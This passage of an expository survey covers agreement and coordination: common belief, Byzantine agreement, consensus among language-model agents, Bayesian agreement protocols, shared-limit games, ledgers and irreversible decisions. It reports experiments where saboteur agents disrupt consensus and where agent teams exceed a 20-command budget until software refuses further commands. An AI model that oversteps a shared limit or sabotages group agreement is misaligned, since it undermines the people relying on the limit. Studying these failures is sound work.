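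Each general did believe in it when acting. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore define action-stamped common belief. A group has it when every member, whenever acting for the group, believes that all members will do their parts, believes that all the others believe this when they act, and so on.

Friedenberg and Halpern then propose a minimum condition for joint behaviour: nobody acts for the group without believing that every member will do their part. This rules out two bank robbers who each happen to disable the half of the alarm system that the other overlooked. They prove that the condition holds in all possible situations exactly when the group has action-stamped common belief that everyone will do their part. The higher levels of belief follow because, if nobody ever acts without the belief, a member who is acting considers possible only situations in which the others also have it when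 they act. The proof is short and works for any other belief, so the argument depends mainly on whether one accepts the condition as a description of joint behaviour.

The distinction matters in their example of a collapsed building. Rescuers can wait a week for heavy machinery or go in and brace the roof so that a robot can remove it. Once they brace the roof, leaving becomes more dangerous. They go in expecting the robot within two or three hours, but it takes nearly eight. A robot that requires common belief would not start, because the rescuers might have given up on it by then, but one that considers only what they believed when they braced the roof can go ahead.

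But the rescuers' belief could have been wrong. If the robot had broken down on the way, they would still have met the condition when they went in, but they would have been trapped for a week. The robot can learn that the bracing is complete before starting, whereas the rescuers must rely on a forecast. If they could undo the first step, a wrong forecast would mostly waste effort. The definition of action-stamped common belief also does not specify how sure the first mover should be. With the payoffs of the mail game, acting first is worthwhile if the chance that the other follows is above 2/3. If the loss from acting alone is 99 instead of 2, the chance must be above 99%. The definition does not help Gray's generals either, because for simultaneous actions it amounts to ordinary common belief.

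### Agreement when some members are faulty

In the examples so far, the members are honest and the channel may fail. Byzantine agreement is the problem of reaching a common decision when the channel works but some members may break down or lie, including by telling different things to different people. All sound members must eventually reach the same decision, and if they all start with the same value, they must choose it. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in 1980 that when messages arrive on time, a group of N members can do this with B faulty ones exactly when N ≥ 3B + 1, which means more than two thirds must be sound.

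Three members cannot reliably coordinate if one of them is faulty. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants. A sound lieutenant must obey a sound commander, and two sound lieutenants must act alike even if the commander is faulty. The first lieutenant receives "attack", and the second tells him that the order was "retreat". If the second is lying, the commander is sound and the first must attack. If the commander instead sent conflicting orders, the first lieutenant hears the same things, so he still attacks. But the second lieutenant is then sound and retreats by the same reasoning, so two sound members act differently. More discussion does not help, because a faulty member can keep its story consistent. If a group has N members, of whom up to B may be faulty, and N is at most 3B, it can be divided into three blocs of no more than B members, and one faulty bloc can prevent agreement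 in the same way.

With a fourth member, each of three lieutenants can compare his order with the other two's reports and follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies, two of the three versions are still correct. If the commander is faulty, all three lieutenants compare the same versions and reach the same result. Signatures remove the two-thirds requirement, because a lieutenant cannot forge an order and conflicting signed orders show that the commander is faulty.

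Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed in 1985 that if messages always arrive but may take any length of time, and even one member may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the others both agree and eventually decide. The others cannot distinguish a crashed member from a slow one, so they may wait forever, or go ahead and contradict a decision the slow member has already made. The proof constructs a sequence of delays that keeps the group undecided. Any protocol that avoided this would reach a point where one member's next step settled the outcome. If that member fell silent, the others would have to decide without knowing which outcome the step had settled.

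The result means that no protocol can guarantee completion under these conditions, but some protocols never produce conflicting decisions. Some of these can finish once messages arrive promptly enough. Others make random choices and finish with probability 1. A group facing an irreversible choice may prefer a protocol that can stall to one that can lead its members to act on conflicting decisions.

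### Language models trying to agree

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested a simple version of the problem, in which groups of 4, 8 or 16 language-model agents had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and in every round saw everyone's proposals and reasons. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another.

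Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Merely mentioning that there might be saboteurs lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most groups that failed ran out of time. Real saboteurs also mainly prevented agreement and rarely led a group to an invalid result.

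When all the agents are honest, they can solve this task almost immediately with a fixed convention that everyone adopts the lowest number proposed in the first round. The agents had all the information they needed, but they had no shared rule for choosing a number.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used an outside program to apply part of such a rule. The program removed an equal number of the highest and lowest proposals before the honest agents saw them. The groups had 15 honest agents running the small model Llama-3.2-3B, plus a varying number of saboteurs. The table gives the share of runs in which all honest agents ended with the same number when the program removed six proposals from each end.

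| Saboteurs | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs. The saboteurs also had instructions to propose extreme values, which the filter is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer saboteur could propose values within the honest agents' range. The improvement without saboteurs shows that the filter also helps honest agents converge.

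Copies of one model may share habits that partly replace an explicit rule. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), pairs of copies that could not communicate scored above standard equilibrium play in most types of game, but larger teams coordinated far less reliably. These habits may not carry over to other models. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that Hayler and colleagues found frontier agents coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly across models. Wording can also affect coordination, as *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found by rephrasing one of its games.

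The two experiments on agreeing on a number used small models, so their success rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) used a far more capable model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to design a consensus protocol, with about 98,000 lines supporting its formal model and proofs. Agents can run a proven protocol as ordinary software instead of having to reach agreement through conversation.

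### Agreeing on an estimate

Before acting, a group often has to judge how likely something is. Approximate agreement may then be enough, and language models seem to reach it more easily than exact agreement. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents discussed their opinions, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1. At the end, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.083. But a group can converge on a bad estimate, so it matters how its members use one another's opinions.

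Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people's estimates must be equal if the estimates are common knowledge between them. He assumed that they start with the same probabilities for every state of the world (a common prior) and update them by Bayes' rule. Neither has to know what evidence the other has. If they reach common knowledge by exchanging estimates, each must also report honestly and know what kinds of evidence the other could have seen.

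Suppose one of ten valves has failed, each equally likely, and there will be a flood if it is valve 4 or 5. Alice's gauge shows whether the failed valve is among 1–4, 5–8 or 9–10. Bob's shows whether it is among 1–5, among 6–9, or valve 10. Both know how the two gauges work. Valve 1 has failed, so Alice puts the risk of a flood at 1 in 4 and Bob puts it at 2 in 5.

| Message | What the listener learns | Listener's estimate |
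|---|---|---|
| Alice: "25%" | The valve is not 9 or 10 | Bob stays at 40% |
| Bob: "40%" | The valve is among 1–5 | Alice stays at 25% |
| Alice: "25%" | The valve is not 5 | Bob moves to 25% |

Alice's second message repeats her first, but Bob learns more from it. If her gauge had shown 5–8, Bob's message would have left valve 5 as the only possibility, and she would have said 100%.

Two people can agree without revealing everything they know. Suppose each sees the result of a different fair coin toss, and both estimate the chance that the coins match. Each says 50% whatever they see, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although they would know the answer if they shared what they saw.

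In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson asked whether such conversations might take impossibly long. He showed that two people with a common prior can agree to within ε, with at most a δ chance of failure, after exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) bits, however much they know. Each new estimate takes account of the last one announced, so its expected squared error is lower by the average squared gap between the two. As long as the gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, each message reduces the expected squared error by at least δε². For estimates between 0 and 1, that error cannot start above 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such reductions. With ε and δ both equal to 0.1, the limit is 1,000 messages.

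Aaronson expected communication to be the main obstacle to agreement but concluded that it was not, which makes it harder to ignore the common prior as a possible cause of disagreement. He also shows that ordinary conversation is far from the theory. If Bob puts the chance of an event at 5% and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. Updating correctly would also take a great deal of calculation. Aaronson's method for approximating it takes time exponential in 1/ε⁶, which he calls impractical.

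In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replace perfect Bayesian reasoning with a condition that people and programs can more plausibly meet. They consider a doctor and a predictive model that discuss one case a day and later learn the outcome. The condition, conversation calibration, requires each party's estimates to be right on average, given the other's last estimate. For example, on all the days when the doctor says 40% and the model answers 25%, a quarter of the patients should have the disease.

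If both parties are calibrated in this way over enough days, then on all but a fraction δ of those days they agree to within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This matches Aaronson's bound but doesn't require a common prior, and the final estimates are more accurate than either party's first ones. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to make any predictive model meet the condition. The guarantee covers a long series of cases, so it offers little assurance for a single irreversible decision with no comparable record. They also prove a version for a single case, but it assumes Bayesian reasoners with a shared and correct prior.

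### Agreeing on an action

Two people can agree on what to do while their estimates still differ. Suppose closing all ten valves costs 3 and a flood costs 10, so closing them is worthwhile if the risk of a flood is above 30%. At first, Bob would close them and Alice would not. If closing them cost only 2, both would close them from the start, although their estimates are 15 points apart.

Close estimates can also lead to different actions. If closing the valves costs 3, a person who puts the risk at 29% leaves them open and one who puts it at 31% closes them. Each would consider the other's choice only 0.1 worse than their own. Collina and colleagues define parties as agreeing on actions to within ε if each considers the other's recommended action at most ε worse than the best one. The parties need to announce only the actions they favour, and the bound falls to 1/(εδ) rounds. With ε and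 δ at 0.1, this is 100 rounds instead of 1,000, although ε now measures a loss in value rather than a gap in probability.

An action can also reveal less than an estimate does. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, compare a bid that reveals what a trader thinks an asset is worth with one that reveals only whether she thinks the price is too high or too low. They note that models can have widely different outcomes even when they differ only in how much actions reveal. When closing the valves costs 3, Alice would at first leave them open whatever her gauge showed, so Bob would learn nothing from her first recommendation.

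Collina and colleagues measure the value of every action by the human's preferences, so their protocol does not settle conflicts of interest. Suppose Alice and Bob both put the risk of a flood at 25% if the valves stay open. Closing the valves would mean a loss of 3 for each of them, while a flood would mean a loss of 10 for Alice and 100 for Bob. Alice prefers to leave the valves open because her expected loss is only 2.5, but Bob's is 25, so he wants to close them. They agree about the risk, so sharing more evidence would help only if it changed their estimate.

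## Staying within a shared limit

Alice and Bob had to choose one action for both of them. More often, parties choose separate actions that draw on the same supply, so what one takes limits what the others can take. Owners of electric cars on one street can each charge as fast as they like until the transformer reaches its capacity. In an ordinary game, each player has a fixed list of possible actions, but here the list depends on what the others do. *A distributed primal-dual algorithm for computation of generalized Nash equilibria* (Yi and Pavel, 2017) traces the study of such games to Gérard Debreu's work of 1952.

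A set of actions is a generalised Nash equilibrium if it satisfies the shared constraint and no party can gain by changing only its own action to another that the constraint still allows.

### Why moving first pays

Suppose two farmers, Ada and Ben, share a reservoir. As with the three farms, drawing more than 10 units in a season ruins it permanently. This time, the value of extra water falls gradually as a farmer takes more. A supply of x units is worth 8x − x²/2 to Ada and 6x − x²/2 to Ben, so a little more water is worth 8 − x per unit to Ada and 6 − x to Ben. With no limit, Ada would take 8 units and Ben 6, a total of 14.

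With the limit, Ada takes whatever Ben leaves, up to 8 units, and Ben takes whatever Ada leaves, up to 6. Every split of the 10 units that gives Ada between 4 and 8 is therefore an equilibrium. If Ada has 7 and Ben has 3, both would like more, but neither can take more without breaking the limit.

| Ada's and Ben's units | Value to Ada | Value to Ben | Total value | Value of extra water to Ada, per unit | Value of extra water to Ben, per unit |
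|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 32 | 10 | 42 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 and 4 | 30 | 16 | 46 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 and 5 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 45 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 and 6 | 24 | 18 | 42 | 4 | 0 |

If Ada draws first, she takes 8 units and leaves Ben 2. If Ben draws first, he takes 6 and leaves her 4. Each gets 4 more units by going first, so both have a reason to open their gates early. The limit protects the reservoir, but it doesn't prevent them from racing to draw first.

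The definition also assumes that nobody can break the limit. The three farms could overdraw, and whether each held back depended on what it expected the others to do. Ada and Ben can't exceed their limit, so something outside the game has to enforce it.

### One price for everyone

The last two columns of the table give each farmer's shadow price, the value of one more unit of the shared limit. When Ada has 8 units and Ben has 2, more water is worth nothing to her and 4 per unit to him. If one whole unit moved from Ada to Ben, she would lose 0.5 and he would gain 3.5. The split is still an equilibrium, because the definition considers only changes that one party can make alone.

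In a variational equilibrium, all parties have the same shadow price. *Asynchronous distributed algorithms for seeking generalized Nash equilibria* (Yi and Pavel, 2018) defines generalized Nash and variational equilibria with nearly identical systems of equations, except that each party has its own shadow price in the first. If Ada has *a* units and Ben has the other 10 − *a*, their prices are equal when 8 − *a* = 6 − (10 − *a*), which gives *a* = 6. Ada gets 6 units, Ben gets 4, and the common price is 2. A strongly monotone game has exactly one variational equilibrium (Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad, 2026, *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*). Ada and Ben's game meets this condition because the value of an extra unit of water falls steadily as each of them uses more, and neither's use affects the value of the other's.

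The common price also gives the highest total value here, because the total is 46 − (a − 6)². In *Peer-to-Peer Electricity Market Analysis*, Le Cadre, Jacquot and colleagues (2018) prove a similar result for households that trade electricity with their neighbours. If all the households value the traded power at the same price, the variational equilibria are exactly the outcomes that maximise total welfare. The researchers consider it very unlikely that every pair of traders would arrive at the same valuation without a coordinator. If they don't, the market could end up at other generalised equilibria, some of which are less efficient.

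A common price does not maximise total value if the parties also affect each other in ways the limit doesn't cover. Suppose each unit Ada uses washes fertiliser onto Ben's land and reduces the value he gets by 2. She ignores this, so the variational equilibrium is still 6 units for Ada and 4 for Ben, with a total value of 34. With 5 units each, the total would be 35.

Yi and Pavel describe the common price as treating everyone "without any discrimination", but its effect depends on the units in which each party measures value. If Ben expressed all his values in a unit half as large, his numbers would double and his choices would stay the same, but the variational equilibrium would move to 5⅓ units for Ada and 4⅔ for Ben. The method therefore needs a common measure such as money, and a price in money favours those who can pay more. Rosen's 1965 version, the normalised equilibrium, makes the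 choice of measure explicit by giving each party a weight and dividing the common price by it. The variational equilibrium is the case where all the weights are equal. With a weight of 3 for Ada and 1 for Ben, Ada gets 7 units and Ben gets 3.

### Searching for the price

Ada and Ben can find the common price without revealing their value formulas.

1. A coordinator announces a price.
2. Each farmer replies with the amount they would want at that price, which is 8 minus the price for Ada and 6 minus the price for Ben.
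3. The coordinator adds up the replies and changes the price by 0.25 for every unit by which the total differs from 10, upwards if demand is too high and downwards if it is too low.
4. They repeat this until the price settles.

| Round | Price, starting from 0 | Total demand | Price, starting from 4 | Total demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 11 | 2.5 | 9 |
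| 4 | 1.75 | 10.5 | 2.25 | 9.5 |

Both searches approach a price of 2, halving the remaining gap each round. But if the farmers actually drew these amounts, the search that starts from 0 would ruin the reservoir in the first season. When overshooting is irreversible, the search has to use proposed draws instead of actual ones, or approach the limit from below.

If the farmers run the search on proposals, the gates stay shut until they have agreed, but the final proposals can still exceed the limit. In the search from 0, total demand exceeds 10 in every round, so the farmers need a last step that brings the total within the limit. For example, they could cut the fourth round's proposals of 6.25 and 4.25 in proportion, to about 5.95 and 4.05.

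In the search from 4, the farmers could draw real water in every round. They would leave 4 units unused in the first season, then 2, then 1, for a total of 8 if they continued indefinitely. This search is safe only under certain conditions:

- The steps must be small enough. With a step of 0.75 instead of 0.25, demand jumps from 6 to 12 in the second round. The largest safe step is 0.5, and the coordinator can work this out only by knowing how strongly demand responds to the price.
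- Reports must be up to date. If each total reaches the coordinator one round late and demand starts at 6, it runs 6, 8, 10, 11.
- The farmers' needs must not rise suddenly, because a price that was safe for the old needs may be too low for the new ones.

Even with late reports, the search eventually settles at 10. More generally, Yi and Pavel prove that their 2018 method, in which parties update at their own pace using old information, converges if the delays have an upper bound and the steps are small enough. Nobody has to wait for the slowest party, but the parties could still overdraw a reservoir before the method converges, which is a serious problem if one overdraft can ruin it.

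### When users see only their neighbours

The coordinator needs to hear from everyone. *Distributed GNE seeking under partial-decision information over networks* (Pavel, 2018) removes the coordinator and lets each party communicate only with its neighbours. Each party keeps estimates of what all the others are doing, a copy of the price, and a running correction. Neighbours exchange these values, and each party adjusts its own in response. The network must be connected, so that information can eventually travel from any party to any other.

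No party has to know the overall limit. Suppose Ada and Ben each know only that their own share is 5 units. Each raises their copy of the price when they use more than their share and lowers it when they use less. If Ada's copy is higher than Ben's, the correction gradually moves part of his share to her. The process settles when the copies agree, which happens once 1 unit has moved and Ada uses 6 units and Ben uses 4. In a long chain of farms, the same adjustments pass from neighbour to neighbour. The estimates of other parties' actions matter when distant parties affect one's own costs, as when competing producers sell in one market.

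Pavel proves that all the copies and estimates converge to the variational equilibrium. Until they do, a farm can use more than its share, because the price responds to overuse only after it happens. Tatarenko and colleagues replace the price copies with a penalty that grows with the excess over the limit. Each party adjusts its action to reduce the penalty and its own costs, giving its own costs less weight over time. This method also works for limits that are not simple sums. During the search, it keeps each party within its own private range but does not guarantee that the total stays within the shared limit. If the penalty were half the square of the excess and the farmers' own interests counted a tenth as much, Ada and Ben would settle at about 10.19 units. The excess disappears only as the weight on their own interests approaches zero.

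Farmers who must never overdraw their reservoir could trade their shares instead. If Ada and Ben have 5 units each, more water is worth 3 per unit to Ada and 1 to Ben. If Ben gives up a quarter of the current difference between these values in each round, Ada's share rises from 5 to 5.5, then 5.75, and so on towards 6. The shares always add up to 10, and the reservoir is safe as long as Ben reduces his draw before Ada increases hers.

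All of these methods rely on honest answers. If Ada asks for 2 units more than she wants at every price, the price settles at 3 and she gets 7 units. She gains 1.5 if the price is only a signal. If she had to pay it, she would do better to understate her demand. The proposals still add up to 10, so her lie takes water from Ben without endangering the reservoir. Yi and Pavel say that one reason to look for equilibria, rather than plans that maximise total welfare, is that agents may deceive others to get more of a resource. At an equilibrium, no agent has an incentive to depart from the final split on its own, but agents can still have an incentive to misreport during the search.

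### Quotas, reservations and ledgers

A price helps to choose a split but does not stop anyone from drawing more. Quotas do, even when the parties lose contact. For the three farms, however, quotas left some water unused. Equal quotas would give Ada and Ben a total value of 45, only 1 less than the best split.

A ledger keeps the running total and blocks any action that would take it over the limit. If the three farms draw one after another, each can take what it needs until the total reaches 10. They then use 9.5 units on average, the same as under the planner who sees all three needs, without exchanging messages. The last farm to draw bears the shortage. When all three need 6 units, the first gets 6, the second 4 and the third nothing. If the farms can sell spare water, the first could take all 10, so the ledger would also need a cap on each farm.

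A ledger does not end the race between Ada and Ben either. Whoever reaches the ledger first gets their preferred amount, and the total value is 42, less than under equal quotas. They could avoid this by using the price search to set quotas of 6 and 4 before the season.

The ledger must also check and record each draw in a single step. If it checks two requests before recording either, it may approve both when there is water for only one. For an irreversible action, this step has to come before the action takes effect.

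Reservations are useful when a party doesn't yet know how much it will need. It asks the ledger to set aside an amount, uses up to that amount, and returns the rest. If Ada reserves 6 units and uses only 3, the others can use the remaining 3 once she releases them. Reservations can also block everyone. If two parties hold 5 units each and both need 6 to finish a job, neither can continue until the other gives something up. An expiry date solves this only if the ledger rejects late draws. Otherwise, a slow party might use water already reserved for someone else.

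### A team of agents with a budget of 20

Heng tested some of these arrangements on language-model agents in the company preprint that also reported the hidden-event study. The tests used TeamBench, a set of tasks for teams whose members have different roles. In one task, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 commands. Heng ran each arrangement five times, always with gpt-6-sol.

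| Arrangement | Runs that exceeded 20 commands |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Running total shown to the agents | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses any command after the 20th | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

Ordinary teams issued between 57 and 72 commands. Showing them the running total reduced the median from 70 to 29, which was still over the budget. When the software enforced the budget, it stopped every run at exactly 20 commands and refused between 1 and 32 further attempts.

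The zeros were certain in advance because the software refused any command over the limit, but it was less certain that the teams would still make progress. Teams with the ledger scored an average of 0.874 out of 1 for partial completion, compared with 0.860 for ordinary teams and 0.960 for teams with fixed quotas. Four of five runs with quotas met every requirement, compared with two of five with the ledger. But the ledger runs also had to pass an extra check before finishing, so the comparison doesn't show that quotas are better.

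Heng concludes that showing agents a shared total is not enough and that every shared limit needs an owner. The theorem behind this claim covers parties that check only their own spending. An agent that can see the team has used 20 commands can stop, so the theorem does not explain why four of the five teams continued. Their failure shows how this model behaved on one task. With only five runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Independent researchers would need to repeat the test with other models before anyone relied on the rate.

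In an earlier round of 27 runs, the ledger made no difference because it counted entries in an internal record that the task already limited, while the teams were exceeding the limit on actual commands. Similarly, a water ledger that records only the flow through the main gates would miss what a farmer draws with a private pump.

### What a ledger has to know

A ledger holds a total that may not be visible to any party. Heng shows that for a budget of identical units, the ledger needs to store only how many are left, not who used the rest or why. It needs the exact number, because treating any two remainders as the same would lead to errors on some requests. For example, a ledger that treated 3 units left the same as 7 could not handle a request for 4 correctly in both cases. A budget of 20 has 21 possible remainders, from 0 to 20, so the ledger needs 5 bits of memory.

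The price coordinator also needs little information, since total demand is enough to update the price. Neither arrangement requires anyone to know how much each party values the resource. But a fixed budget is an easier case than a fishery, where the safe catch depends on how many fish remain. That number can't be worked out from a ledger of past catches alone.

The ledger's power is also narrow. It can block an action that would exceed the limit, but it cannot require anyone to act or choose among plans that fit the limit. As long as nobody can change the limit, reset the count or decide whose request comes first, the ledger limits everyone without giving anyone final authority. For Ada or Ben, control over the order of requests would by itself be worth 8.

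The parties can avoid trusting a single operator by each keeping a copy of the ledger and using a Byzantine agreement protocol to approve every entry. If the protocol stalls, the water stays in the reservoir, but the farmers could lose their harvest if the delay is long.

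## Taking steps that cannot be undone

As with the stalled ledger, delaying an irreversible step can both prevent harm and cause it. The two effects are easiest to compare when only one party has to decide.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a company can build a dam that nobody could later remove. The dam is equally likely to gain the company 10 or lose it 6, so building now is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2 on average. A geological survey next year will show which outcome to expect. If the company waits and builds only after good news, it gains 10 half the time and otherwise loses nothing, an average of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a gain next year counts for 90% of the same gain today, waiting is worth 4.5 now, compared with 2 for building immediately.

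Waiting is better by 2.5, because it avoids an expected loss of 3 and gives up only 0.5 by delaying a good dam. This advantage depends on the decision to build being irreversible. If the company could remove a bad dam and recover the whole loss, building at once would be worth 5 before any removal cost. Waiting would then be better only if removal cost more than 1 in today's value.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, developed this reasoning for choices such as whether to build on wild land. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. For the dam, this is 2.7, the difference between 4.5 if the company waits a year and uses the survey and 1.8 if it waits a year and then builds without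 it. Investment economists use a related measure, the net advantage of waiting, which is 2.5 for the dam. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows how the two measures differ.

More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive even if the average stays the same. A dam that gains 14 or loses 10 is still worth 2 today, but waiting for the survey is now worth 6.3. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes irreversible investment as especially sensitive to risk. For the original dam, waiting is worthwhile even with an imperfect survey, as long as it is right more than about 65% of the time.

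Henry's general result is that a rational decision-maker who expects to learn more before later choices will take a less irreversible position today. Participants in the laboratory study *Experimental evidence on the irreversebility effect* did so when choosing portfolios and investments. The result holds for all-or-nothing choices like the dam, but it can fail for decisions about how much to build. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the result applies more widely than economists had recognised, but not to decision-makers who are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

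### When a rival may build first

Now suppose there is a chance p that a rival takes the site during the year of waiting. Waiting is then worth 4.5 × (1 − p), which falls below 2 when p exceeds 5/9 (about 0.56). Above that threshold, the company should build without the survey, even though the dam is as risky as before.

The rival is making the same calculation, so p depends on what each expects of the other. Suppose three companies want the site. If several try to build at the same moment, a lottery picks one and the others pay nothing. The table shows what one company can expect.

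| What the other two do | Build now | Wait for the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 2 | 1.5 |
| One builds and one waits | 1 | 0 |
| Both build | 0.67 | 0 |

Building now is better in every row, so all three try to build. Each expects 0.67, although each would expect 1.5 if they all waited. Each company judges the risk correctly but rushes because most of the benefit from its waiting would go to the others.

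With only two companies, each expects 2.25 if both wait and 2 if it builds while the other waits. Waiting together is then an equilibrium, but so is building together, which gives each company 1. A company should wait only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will.

The rush is more harmful when outsiders or rivals share the losses. Suppose a bad dam causes losses of 12 instead of 6, and the three companies share them equally, whoever builds. Building the dam now loses the group 1 on average. The builder still expects to gain 3, because it has a 50% chance of gaining 10 and a 50% chance of losing only 4, its third of the damage. The other two companies expect to lose 2 each.

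A rule against building before the survey would raise each company's expected gain in the original example from 0.67 to 1.5. It has to bind all three, since a company that kept to it alone would get nothing.

### Waiting for someone else to try

The survey arrives whether or not anyone builds. Suppose instead that the only way to learn is to build a dam and see what happens. Two companies own separate sites on the same kind of rock, so a dam on one reveals the value of both. Each company would rather go second, because the first to build expects 2, while a company that waits and copies the other a year later only if the dam succeeds expects 4.5.

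In the equilibrium where both follow the same rule, each builds in any given year with some probability q, as long as nobody has built yet. A company will leave its choice to chance only if waiting is also worth exactly 2. If the other builds this year, waiting is worth 4.5. If not, the company will be in the same position next year, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 today. So

4.5q + 1.8(1 − q) = 2,

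which gives q = 2/27, or about 7.4%. The first dam appears in the seventh year on average, and there is a 21% chance that nobody builds within ten years. Each company expects 2, the same as if both had built immediately and learned nothing from each other. The delay uses up the entire value of the information. If the companies drew lots to decide who went first, each would expect 3.25.

Adding more companies lengthens the delay, even though more of them could learn from the first dam. With ten companies instead of two, each can hope that one of the nine others will go first, and the first dam appears after about twelve years on average.

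The rule that helped the three rivals would be disastrous here. If nobody may build until there is evidence, and only building can produce that evidence, nobody will ever build. A group that wants to regulate irreversible steps therefore needs to know whether evidence will appear without anyone taking the step, and whether whoever goes first takes something from the others or teaches them something. If a first trial is the only source of evidence, the group can choose who makes it and share the cost.

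### Cooperation that can only rise

An irreversible step can also be a concession to a partner. A country that destroys its weapons, or a fishing fleet that scraps its boats, makes the other side better off and cannot easily take the benefit back. Lockwood and Thomas (2002) study this in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, where two sides each choose a level of cooperation every period and can never lower it. A side's payoff, π(own level, other's level), falls when it cooperates more and rises when the other side does. Both discount the future by a factor δ between 0 and 1.

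In one example, each side's payoff is the other's level minus half the square of its own. If both choose level c, each gets c − c²/2 per period, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at c = 1. If they could choose only once, each would choose 0.

They cannot go straight to 1. If one side stays at 0 while the other jumps, it gets 1 in every later period instead of 0.5, and the other can't withdraw what it has given. The injured side can only refuse to go any further. A planned series of levels c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on is therefore an equilibrium only if, in every period t,

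π(cₜ₋₁, cₜ) / (1 − δ) ≤ π(cₜ, cₜ) + δπ(cₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) + δ²π(cₜ₊₂, cₜ₊₂) + …

The left-hand side is the value of stopping. If one partner skips its step in period t, it stays at its old level while the other moves up as planned, and both then stay where they are forever. The right-hand side is the value of continuing with the plan.

This condition rules out a final step. A side that skipped the final step would avoid a sacrifice and lose nothing, because its partner would have no further steps to withhold. Both sides would therefore skip it, making the previous step the final one. The same reasoning would then apply to each earlier step, so neither side would take the first. Cooperation can begin only if there is always another increase to come, so the steps have to get smaller as the levels approach a limit.

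For the example, the best equilibrium plan makes the two sides of the condition equal, which simplifies to

next level = first level + (current level)² / (2δ).

With δ = 0.8, the highest first level that works is 0.40. The table compares it with a slightly more ambitious start.

| Period | Starting at 0.40 | Starting at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
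| 5 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 0.785 | – |

The first plan approaches 0.8. The second passes the efficient level of 1 in the tenth period and would have to keep accelerating, which makes both sides worse off. Neither side would believe the other would carry it out, so the plan fails in the first period.

The limit of 0.8 equals the discount factor, δ. At level c, a small increase in cooperation lowers a side's payoff by c per unit in each period. The partner's next step raises that payoff by 1 per unit, but it comes one period later, so it counts for only δ. When c is above δ, each step has to be larger than the one before to keep the other side raising its cooperation, and the increases cannot level off.

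Lockwood and Thomas prove that when payoffs change smoothly with cooperation, without kinks, cooperation stays below the efficient level however patient the two sides are. Near that level, a further joint increase brings almost no gain, while a side that skips its step still avoids a substantial burden. But the resulting loss in payoff disappears as discounting goes to zero. In the example, the average discounted payoff is δ/2, which is 0.40 when δ is 0.8 and 0.495 when δ is 0.99, compared with 0.5 at the efficient level. Shorter periods have the same effect as greater patience, so two sides that can check each other's progress and respond every month should lose less than two that do so every ten years.

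The outcome is closer to all or nothing when payoffs are linear. Suppose each unit of cooperation lowers the giver's payoff by 1 per period and raises the partner's by 2, with no further benefit once both have reached level 1. Cooperation can approach the efficient level if δ is above 0.5, but there is none if δ is 0.5 or less. With δ = 0.8, it rises through 0.38, 0.61 and 0.76 toward 1.

Even very patient sides can lose a great deal if the benefit of cooperation jumps at the last step. In an example from Lockwood and Thomas, each unit of cooperation lowers the giver's payoff by 0.5 and raises the partner's by 1, but the partner's total benefit jumps to 2 when the giver reaches level 1. Neither side takes the last step, because the other would have nothing left to offer in return. The average payoff approaches 0.5, although both sides would get 1.5 if they finished. The example assumes that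 a side gains nothing directly from its own last step. If that step would avert a disaster for everyone, it might be worth taking even with nothing in return.

Cooperation can also grow gradually when both sides are free to reverse it, so a slow start does not by itself show that irreversibility is the obstacle. Lockwood and Thomas mention international tariff cuts, which governments made in stages although they could have raised tariffs again. *Gradual Cooperation in the Existence of Outside Options* (Furusawa and Kawakami, 2006) attributes gradual cooperation to doubt about whether a partner will stay. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be a stayer or someone who has a 20% chance each year of receiving an offer too good to refuse. If the partner is still there after five years, the probability that they are a stayer has risen from 50% to 75%, and after ten years it is 90%. This makes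 the future of the relationship more valuable, so each side can resist a greater temptation to cheat and the two can cooperate more. When cooperation is hard to sustain, they may do better with a small test in the first period that reveals which kind of partner each has.

### Paying into a joint project

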